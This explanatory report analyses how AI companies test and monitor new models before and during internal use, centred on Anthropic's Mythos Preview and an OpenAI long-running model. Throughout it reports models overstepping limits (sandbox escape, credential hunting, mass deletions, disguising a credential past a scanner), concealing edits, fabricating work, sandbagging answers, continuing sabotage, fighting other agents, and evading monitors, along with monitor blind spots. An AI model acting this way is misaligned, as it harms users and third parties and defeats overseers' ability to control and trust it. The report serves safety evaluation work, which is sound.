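The review is better at finding known problems than new ones. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitors on realistic examples of cheating. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough for them to count as severe. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitors had caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of those examples fell below the threshold for severe cases. Anthropic considered this second test unrealistically difficult, because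 it doesn't train its models against these monitors.

### Attempts by security staff to provoke a theft

Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, which protect many other credentials. They used direct pressure and malicious standing instructions, among other methods, and recorded whether the model refused, helped or told the user what was going on. Any willingness to help would have been a bad result, because a company cannot undo the theft of its weights.

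This test was improvised, so the specialists could follow up on anything odd. But improvised sessions are hard to repeat on the next model or to turn into a score. The team also tested the model's ability to evade safeguards in general.

### What the team found

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning unwanted aims pursued consistently across situations. It recommended going ahead with internal use. According to Anthropic, the model refused to help steal weights or root keys, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

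Other findings were more worrying. The model was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes invented inputs or claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. On difficult mathematics problems, it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic noted that the model's skill made such fabrications harder, but still possible, for reviewers to detect.

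None of this led the team to recommend against internal use, and Anthropic did not publish a threshold for doing so. Fabricated work is a serious problem in a model that will help with safety research, where a false result can look like good news. An outsider can't tell whether the team judged the problem to be minor or expected people to catch it.

The refusals also cover a limited set of situations. A model that refuses a direct request to do harm may still continue harm that seems to be under way. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) highlights later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In these tests, Mythos Preview never sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when testers placed it partway through a task in which an agent had already begun sabotaging the research, an early version continued the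 sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

### What happened after access opened

Once staff were using the model widely, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful, and it shut down every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model published internal technical material on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against the user's wishes.

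In several cases the model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys. It found some that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it, including credentials for messaging services and for the company's code. Sometimes it kept trying to get around an obstacle after the software had warned it not to.

A few incidents involved concealment. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the files' change history. In another, it accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question through a prohibited method. It worked out its own answer and reasoned that the answer it gave should not be too accurate. Interpretability researchers found internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion during these episodes.

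The best-known incident happened during a behavioural test of a version already in internal use. A simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model got onto the internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The model did not show that it could reach its own weights, which were on a separate system.

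Anthropic also used automated monitors to estimate how often several kinds of behaviour occurred in internal use. Most of the examples involved earlier versions of the model. A completion is a single response from the model, and one long task can contain many.

| Behaviour | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Searching for credentials that the user had not provided | Under 0.01% of completions |
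| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Writing a script that pressed the approval key for the other agent | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Adding a security flaw to software in a sandbox, then reporting it as an existing flaw | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Sharing internal data without authorisation | Putting confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |
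| Trying to manipulate a model that was judging its work | Adding instructions aimed at the judge | Fewer than 10 cases |

These figures include only what the monitors caught. A monitor had also flagged two mass deletions of computing jobs, but Anthropic found that its review process had failed to bring them to researchers' attention.

Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The day's main finding could therefore be correct and still give little warning of what followed. The team had checked whether the model had its own agenda, but the damage came from the model pursuing its users' requests too aggressively.

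Comparisons with the previous model were also misleading. All the versions in use looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations. The added risk came from the model's abilities and how much work staff gave it. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a novice by taking them on harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison because clients choose to climb, whereas people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane. Their objection is fair for the public, but managers inside the company do choose how hard the climb is, because they decide which tasks and permissions the model gets.

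Anthropic says it responded by adding training tasks that tempted the model to gain extra permissions or take destructive shortcuts, and penalised it for doing so. Some tasks began as if the model had already misbehaved, so that it would learn to admit what had gone wrong. The company gave no reward for completing these tasks, since that might have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly. It saw no equally severe incidents with the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

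### Why the day missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic was most worried about long agent sessions, and it concluded that the check had not put enough pressure on the model in them. It gave three reasons.

The first was technical. An investigator model has trouble faking a very long session, because every file and command result it makes up has to agree with everything before it. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, and an audit of a few thousand sessions has almost no chance of finding something that happens once in a million. Anthropic later gave its investigator real computers to work with and copies of Anthropic's own code, which helps with realism because the investigator has less to make up.

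The second reason was that safety conflicted with variety. Keeping the model within a small group limits the harm it can do, but a few testers cannot reproduce the range of tasks that a whole company will give it. More time would help only a little, since the same people would mostly think of the same kinds of task. A team could ask other departments beforehand for their strangest and longest tasks and run them in isolation.

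The third reason was the deadline, which led testers to look for blatant failures. That priority is sensible for stopping a model that would steal its own weights, but it works less well for one that behaves properly for hours and then deletes other people's work when it gets stuck.

Anthropic's review of training had already shown the model getting around network restrictions with the same technique it used in the sandbox escape. A few long tasks that included an obstacle might have shown whether it would do the same in real work.

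Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the centre of a company's control over its models. They would put more weight on opening access in stages, live monitoring and approvals that someone has to renew. The record of Mythos Preview supports them, because internal use exposed problems the check had missed. But monitored use is a poor way to find out whether a model will steal weights or keys, because monitoring may catch the first theft too late. A one-day check is most useful for obvious, irreversible harms like these.

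### Later models

Anthropic still thought the check was worth having, and said it was investing in more tests that run inside the real agent tools. Its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has no heading for a repeat of the check, but describes changes to the audit that address some of the earlier weaknesses. The audit had grown to about 1,450 scenarios, 86 of which started from real internal sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work.

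Staff used early versions of Mythos 5 extensively before its release. Monitoring suggested that it got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, in under 0.01% of completions. In one case, it invented a message from a user approving a change to an experiment and then made the change. In another, which Anthropic described as a "multiagent turf war", a fault caused several agents to share a workspace while they solved mathematics problems. They shut down one another's processes, and some disguised their own to keep them from being shut down.

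In September, Anthropic again reported problems from internal use, this time with Mythos 5.1. The model had sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5, which makes a new check less urgent, though a less capable model can still have faults of its own.

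None of these findings shows whether staff had to wait for test results before using the model. The same question applies to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

OpenAI runs alignment tests during internal deployment, which can lead it to restrict a model that staff are already using. A gate instead keeps the model from staff until the results are in. Another company publishing an equivalent of Anthropic's check would therefore have to describe a block on access and say who lifted it. Ideally, it would also state what result would have kept the block in place, which Anthropic does not do in its own account.

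## Tests that need more than a day

A company with enough computers can run thousands of two-hour test sessions at the same time and finish them in an afternoon. But a 34-hour task still takes 34 hours, because its steps depend on one another. A shortage of specialists also limits testing, since few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and each can read only so many answers in a day.

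Some faults also take time to develop. An agent that keeps notes between jobs acts partly on those notes, so a test that starts with no notes may miss problems that would appear after a month of work.

Understanding a fault can take longer than finding it. In simulated tests, some earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix because it wanted to correct the cause instead of training the models to pass that particular test.

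AI models can take over much of the reading, but people then have to check the models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-run safety research could mislead a company even if no model is trying to sabotage the research. Much of this work has no clear standard of success, so errors can go unnoticed, and people can combine correct findings into an overconfident conclusion. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that graded Mythos Preview. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without relying on the graders' scores, and found few important problems that the graders had missed.

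The times below are estimates for a company that has its software, staff and test environment ready.

| Test | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit of a few thousand short sessions | One day | Computers |
| Replay of recorded internal tasks | One day | Length of the tasks |
| Attempts to provoke theft or sabotage | One day | Specialists on hand |
| Tests of secret-keeping and of reasoning without visible text | One day | Computers |
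| Automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge | One day | Computers |
| Tasks of 10 to 34 hours, with repeats | Two weeks | Steps that depend on one another |
| Search for behaviour as rare as 1 in 100,000 sessions | Two weeks | Computers and human readers |
| Full alignment assessment | Two weeks | Hundreds of hours of expert work |
| Open-ended testing by biologists and chemists | Two weeks | Specialists' time |
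| Controlled trials with human participants | Three months | Recruitment, sessions and grading |
| Agents that share a memory over weeks of work | Three months | Time for the memory to build up |
| Finding the cause of a subtle fault, retraining and retesting | Three months or more | Research with no fixed end |

### Rare behaviour

Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. A short test can easily miss something that rare. A team therefore needs to know how many sessions without a behaviour are enough to show that it is rarer than a given rate.

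Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the team sets this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and:

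**p ≈ 3/n**

If a problem doesn't appear in any of n sessions, the team can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic's full audit of Mythos Preview had about 2,300 sessions. If a behaviour never appeared in them, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 770. At that rate, a company whose agents ran 100,000 sessions a day could see about 130 cases daily.

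To bound a behaviour at 1 in 100,000 sessions, the team needs 300,000 clean ones. The computing this takes depends heavily on how long each session lasts:

| Length of each session | Running at once to finish in 1 day | Running at once to finish in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 25,000 | 1,786 |
| 20 hours | 300,000 | 18,750 |

Twelve two-hour sessions can run back to back in a day, but only one 20-hour session can. Over 14 days, 16 of the 20-hour sessions can run back to back.

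People then have to read whatever the automated monitors flag. If the monitors flag 0.1% of the sessions, that is 300 transcripts, which take 100 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Ten people could read them in ten hours, but a 20-hour session leaves only four hours of a one-day gap. To finish in that time, the company would need 25 readers, and it would have no time left to compile the results or make a decision.

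A flag rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. Anthropic's main monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and at that rate the reading would take 1,000 hours. Anthropic uses a second automated filter that removes 95% of the flags, which would cut the reading to 50 hours, but in a small trial the filter also removed one of five planted attacks. Larger searches can flag more transcripts than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take about three million hours to read at 20 minutes each.

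The rule of three assumes that the team notices every case. If its monitors catch only a fraction r, the bound becomes 3/(rn). On one difficult benchmark, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of attacks. It caught 63% when a long stretch of harmless work preceded the attack, and 32% when harmless work came both before and after. Anthropic considers the last case less like its real practice, because it runs the monitor many times during a session. At 63%, the team would need about 476,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000.

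The calculation also assumes that test sessions resemble real ones. If they don't, running more of them won't correct the estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A model can misbehave in a fifth of such runs and almost never in everyday coding, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in the other.

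Repeating scenarios causes a similar problem. Anthropic's June audit had about 1,450 scenarios, and a team that used them for 300,000 sessions would run each one about 207 times. The team would learn a lot about those scenarios but nothing about faults that appear only in other scenarios.

A model might also deliberately misbehave only rarely, to avoid detection. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by asking them to take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 managed it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier, and Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions without such a source, every model's rate fell to zero. Models often second-guessed themselves when, by their own procedure, they should have acted. These results make it unlikely that models deliberately keep their misbehavior rare for now, although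 a future model may be better at it.

### Long tasks, memory and teams of agents

The risk that an investigator model contradicts itself grows quickly with the length of a simulated session. Suppose each invented result has a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that the tested model could notice. The chance that the simulation is still consistent is then 90% after 20 results and 37% after 200. Giving the tested model a real computer solves much of this problem, but the test then takes as long as the real work.

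Many standard tests include no long tasks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that most alignment benchmarks use a single exchange, and that many use multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model knows about safety more than how it behaves. Experience with long tasks suggests that this omission matters. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned. The main complaints in its essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* are that models do sloppy work and oversell it. The essay's author often gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes such problems more common and more visible.

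Other people's reactions are also hard to fit into a short test. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to try to force the maintainer to reconsider. A test that ends when the agent submits its code would miss the attack.

#### Memory

Anthropic has shown that its audit can miss a fault that depends on memory. To test its methods, it trained a model to add flaws to software only after working in several separate sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour even though Anthropic had not trained the model to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring did flag the harmful behaviour.

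A team can shorten this kind of test by giving the new model memory files copied from agents that have worked for weeks. However, the previous model wrote those files, and the new model may keep different notes or draw different conclusions from them. To test the new model's own memory, the team has to let it work long enough to create one.

#### Teams

Agents that behave well alone may behave worse together, and even 300,000 clean sessions with single agents would not reveal this problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop others from copying it, and agents carried the habit into new tasks. In networks of 256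 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Models that check one another's work could also cooperate to hide problems. Anthropic ran a few small tests in which a model acting as a monitor had a chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

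A company can run a small team test within a day, but it takes longer to find out what happens when agents work together for weeks, pass on notes and review one another's code.

Anthropic has argued that a harmful plan could not easily spread among its agents unnoticed, because they communicate mainly through text that monitors or staff can read. If the plan reached hundreds of agents over a few days, someone would probably see it. The argument is weaker for channels that nobody watches closely, such as the software service through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. Bad habits could also spread without any suspicious message if agents copy shortcuts from one another's work.

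### Evaluation awareness

A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing so, and counting only the transcripts where it says so misses these cases. Anthropic therefore also used a white-box method, which examines activity inside the network, and estimated that Mythos Preview showed signs of evaluation awareness in 29% of transcripts from its behavioural tests.

The 29% figure for conversations is much higher than the 7.6% of turns in which Anthropic found such signs during audits, but a conversation contains many turns. If turns were independent, a rate of 7.6% per turn would produce signs in 29% of conversations after four or five turns. Both estimates depend on how well researchers can interpret internal activity, and nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised.

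More realistic tests help only up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that a realistic setup hid the artificial environment from the models, but they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use when testers asked them directly. Even if the computer environment looks real, a test's content can reveal that it is a test, because convenient opportunities to sabotage a colleague's research are rare in ordinary work.

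Another partial answer is to suppress evaluation awareness inside the network, as Anthropic did on the first day. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that this would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. thezvi is somewhat reassured by natural language autoencoders, which translate a network's internal activity into readable text, but still thinks evaluation awareness could considerably undermine the assessments.

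Anthropic relies most on evidence from real internal use, where the model is not being tested. This evidence is little help to a team deciding whether to open access, because it doesn't exist until staff are already using the model. Replaying recorded tasks is the closest substitute available beforehand. Real work is also less varied and less extreme than a good set of tests, so it may never include a situation that would reveal a hidden fault.

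### Trials with biologists and chemists

A model can answer thousands of technical questions about biological and chemical weapons in an hour, but the answers don't show how much the model would help a person who has to plan the work, recognise mistakes and recover from them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used open-ended testing by experts and two "uplift trials" in biology, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

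Such trials are slow. Suppose a company recruits 40 biologists, gives half of them the model, and has each work on a plan for two days. If it can supervise ten people at a time, the sessions take eight working days. If recruitment and vetting take four weeks and independent grading takes two, the whole trial lasts nearly eight weeks.

Forty participants may be too few. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, a trial with 20 people in each group has about a 30% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, it needs about 80 people in each group. With the same ten places, the sessions then take more than six weeks, and the whole trial takes about three months even if the company hires more graders. Laboratory work adds time because researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

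A company can't save much time by reusing participants for each new model, because they learn from the first trial. It can prepare the tasks, recruit people and collect results from the group without AI before the new model is ready. But collecting those results early makes the comparison less reliable if the two groups differ, and people still have to use the new model before anyone knows how much it helps.

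These trials need not delay all internal use. Their results matter most for decisions about outsiders' access, and the company can identify employees and record their activity. A sensible compromise would be to run automated tests on the first day and restrict the helpful-only version to the people who need it for testing. If the automated scores rise sharply, the company can treat the model as dangerous until the trials are complete.

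### Would an assessment catch a model with hidden goals?

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has broadly consistent unwanted goals that influence most of what it does, even if it usually behaves well to avoid detection. In context-dependent misalignment, unusual situations trigger bad behaviour in an otherwise sound model. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, because the model could recognise rare opportunities and coordinate many small actions. It also expects coherent misalignment to be easier to find, because the goals would influence the model in many more situations.

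In its April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said its assessment had found reckless behaviour but no hidden goals. It reasoned that if the model had an unknown dangerous tendency, either the model had deliberately concealed it or no test had triggered it. Anthropic thought concealment was unlikely because the model would have had to hide the tendency throughout the audit, training and weeks of real work. It said it could not rule out an untriggered tendency, but thought real internal use had made one less likely. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that no unknown tendency would increase the risk.

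Redwood Research argues that current alignment assessments, including this one, provide only weak evidence against coherent misalignment. It does not consider this weakness critical yet, because models at Mythos Preview's level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has hidden goals, and that a model without them would pass the assessment 99% of the time. If a model with hidden goals would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the team's estimate from 5% to about 0.5%. If such a model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 4.8%. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on a low chance that a model with hidden goals would pass. thezvi similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines an assessment much more if the model is dangerous, because only a dangerous model has something to hide.

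#### Can the model keep a secret?

Anthropic's evidence comes partly from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly complete a harmful task while doing its assigned work. When Mythos Preview wrote long passages of reasoning, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, an investigator model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent model could reliably keep it secret.

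These results may not apply to hidden goals, for several reasons. The secrets were in the models' instructions, which Anthropic acknowledges may make them harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. Anthropic also did not train the model specifically for these tasks, so its full ability may be higher. The model could also have failed on purpose to seem incapable. Anthropic was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at keeping the password, but thought it unlikely that the model could fail so convincingly on purpose without leaving signs in its reasoning.

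#### Can the audit find a planted fault?

Anthropic has also tested its methods on models it deliberately made misaligned. In an early exercise, an automated auditor working alone found seven of ten planted behaviours. In a later one, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to undermine Anthropic and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models. However, Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to find in only one major exercise, which used Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model. The results are therefore weak evidence that these methods would catch a capable model that is trying to hide its misalignment.

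The audit failed to find the model with the shared memory file. Anthropic considers this consistent with its argument, since it had already said that an audit might miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the tests or in current use. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi takes the failure as confirmation that a relatively simple strategy could get a misaligned model through every evaluation, if the model developed that strategy during training without anyone noticing.

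Their disagreement depends partly on how to separate coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. In discussing the August report, thezvi points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. Such a model would look sound in every audit but be dangerous in the situations that matter. Anthropic's distinction works well for a fault triggered by an odd phrase, but much less well for one triggered by that confidence.

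#### Would the model give itself away later?

Anthropic also argues, without relying on the assessment, that a model that attacked the company from within would probably do so more than once, giving its monitors several chances to catch it. Even if a model with many opportunities set its rate of attack to make exactly one attack as likely as possible, Anthropic calculates about a 63% chance that it would attack either never or at least twice.

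That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the cases with no attack. At this rate, there is about a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. If any attack happens, there is a 58% chance that it is the only one. The argument therefore relies on Anthropic's separate evidence that current models are poor at controlling how rarely they act. A single attack may also be enough if it cannot be undone, as when weights are stolen.

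There is little practical disagreement about Mythos Preview. thezvi was confident in April that Anthropic had judged the model's alignment correctly. The dispute matters more for its successors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that companies can probably train away faults that are easy to detect, but that there is little evidence yet to rule out much harder ones.

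Anthropic's case also gets weaker as models get better at keeping secrets. The tests of that ability take less than a day, so a company can repeat them on every new model before opening access. It can also set in advance a score above which a clean assessment no longer counts as strong evidence.

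## Opening access in stages under monitoring

A company doesn't have to give a new model to all its staff as soon as the first tests end. It can start with a few dozen people, add several teams, then open access to everyone, and keep testing throughout. Staff bring real tasks that testers would not have thought of. But any damage is real as well, so each stage needs limits on what the model can do, monitoring, and a condition for moving on. A company with 5,000 staff might set them like this:

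| Stage | What agents may do | Monitoring | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 staff from different departments | Work on isolated copies of code, with no publishing and no access to shared systems | Covers every session and can pause it; people also read a random sample | No serious failure, and an explanation for every pause |
| 500 staff | Change shared code after human review, and start small experiments within a spending limit | Covers every session and can pause it | Failure rates below limits set in advance |
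| All 5,000 staff | Most of what the user may do, except for model weights, security settings and the monitoring itself | Covers every session and can pause it | Access lapses unless someone renews it |

It helps to add people and permissions in separate steps. If 450 new users arrive on the day agents gain access to shared code, the company will struggle to tell which change caused a new problem. The company also has to keep the old model running, because managers will hesitate to withdraw a faulty model if doing so stops everyone's work.

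### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff used it under monitoring.

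Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite the submission.

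In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its use of a credential, it disguised the credential to get past it. It wrote openly about doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning. Anyone reading the whole session would have understood what it was doing, but each action looked acceptable on its own.

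OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused internal access and made several changes:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, which its models had been doing poorly.
- It built a trajectory monitor, which reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
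- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The missed behaviour included starting another agent with looser permissions than the task needed, exploring other computers without a good reason, and trying to end every process the model could reach on its machine. The command to end those processes timed out before it ran, so its low severity rating may be partly due to luck.

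OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks or the share of bad actions caught. It also acknowledged that the model might not misbehave the same way on a second run. A replayed session may therefore go well because the safeguards worked or because the model didn't try the same thing again. A team can partly distinguish these explanations by replaying each task many times, with and without the safeguards.

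The company restored limited access after the replay. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised both the pause and the disclosure, but argued that the safeguards leave the underlying fault in place. On this view, a model that will break its instructions to finish a task is still misaligned, even if a monitor usually stops it. The credential case supports him. Better memory for instructions may help a model that has lost track of a rule, but this model knew that it was getting around one.

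### How long each stage should last

Suppose 50 staff each run 20 sessions a day for a week, which makes 7,000 sessions. If a failure occurs in 1 session in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,000 ≈ 50%

There is therefore about an even chance that a week will pass without the failure appearing, even though the model has the fault. If the company then opens access to 5,000 staff who work at the same rate, each day they will run 100,000 sessions and the failure will appear about ten times.

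The next table extends the example. The time for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure comes from the rule of three, which gives 30,000 sessions for a failure this rare. The last two columns show how many failures to expect between the first one and the company's response.

| Staff | Chance of seeing the failure in a week | Time for a 95% chance | Further failures if the response takes an hour | Further failures if it takes a week |
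|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 30 days | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 3 days | 0.04 | 7 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | About 7 hours | 0.4 | 70 |

A small group does not reduce the number of sessions needed to find a rare failure. On average, the failure occurs three times in 30,000 sessions, whether 50 people run them or 5,000. The advantage of a small group is that less goes wrong while the company works out what is happening:

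**Further failures = failure rate × sessions per day × days to respond**

The speed of monitoring limits how far a company can safely widen access. A company that takes a week to read its logs can expect less than one further failure with 50 users, but 70 with 5,000. If it can respond within an hour, it can expect less than one even at the largest stage.

This also suggests a length for each stage. In three days, 50 staff run 3,000 sessions, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions. Three days with 500 staff give the same chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure, and three days with all 5,000 give the same chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure. Keeping access at 50 people for a month would probably reveal the 1-in-10,000 failure too, but much later.

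If a single failure would be intolerable, neither schedule is acceptable, because the failure can happen even in the smallest group. The company then has to prevent the failure rather than wait to detect it.

Three days is a minimum, for several reasons:

- **Missed cases.** If monitoring catches 63% of failures, as Anthropic's did on one difficult test, the chance of detecting the 1-in-10,000 failure in the first week falls from 50% to 36%.
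- **Similar work.** Twenty sessions on one project may reveal little more than a single session would.
- **Long tasks.** A three-day stage cannot include a complete five-day task, and someone also needs time to review the last sessions.
- **New checkpoints.** If the company retrains the model during a stage, it may have to start counting sessions again.

Replay can provide some of this evidence before the first stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50 staff in the example would need 54 days to run that many sessions. But a replay cannot show what staff will ask of a better model, and learning this is a large part of the first stage's purpose.

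### Reviewing logs and interrupting sessions

A company can monitor agents by reading records of what they have done, or by watching sessions as they run and stopping the ones that look dangerous.

| | Reviewing logs afterwards | Monitoring that can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches best | Patterns across many sessions, including kinds of failure that nobody knew to look for at the time | A session that is heading towards damage |
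| Delay | Hours to months | Seconds to about an hour |
| Effect of a false alarm | Someone reads a harmless session | Work stops until someone checks it |
| Main cost | Readers' time | Computing for every session, and interrupted work |

Anthropic relied mainly on log review when staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Two automated monitors, both running the older Claude Opus 4.6, checked records of internal use. The first checked the model's responses, including its reasoning. For most staff, it covered every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The second also checked the prompts, and covered everything the first flagged plus a 25% sample of the steps in which an agent from those tools took an action. After further automated filtering, researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

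A 25% sample of records can cover more than 25% of an agent's actions, because each prompt normally contains the session so far and a later record can reveal an earlier action. If the sampling is random, an action followed by nine more has about a 94% chance of appearing in at least one sampled record. The last action in a session has only a 25% chance, unless the other monitor flags it, so damage caused in the final step is the hardest to catch this way.

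According to Anthropic, log review uncovered several of the most important dangerous actions in internal use, and dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But the company considers it unsuitable for guarding against irreversible harm. If an agent published a secret, for example, reviewers would find out only after the secret was public.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI monitoring system that can interrupt an agent. Detectors that use little compute read activity inside the network at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the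 safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The long-running model took that long to find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the guide to a similar system for customers, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. It recommends human approval for consequential actions because OpenAI's monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

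Actions that nobody can reverse have to be checked before they happen. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic used either a sandbox or an automated classifier that could block actions. It had not tested these safeguards against the worst outcomes in its risk report, such as a model stealing its own weights, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. It still expected the safeguards to make a serious attack somewhat harder to carry out and easier to notice.

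#### False alarms and cost

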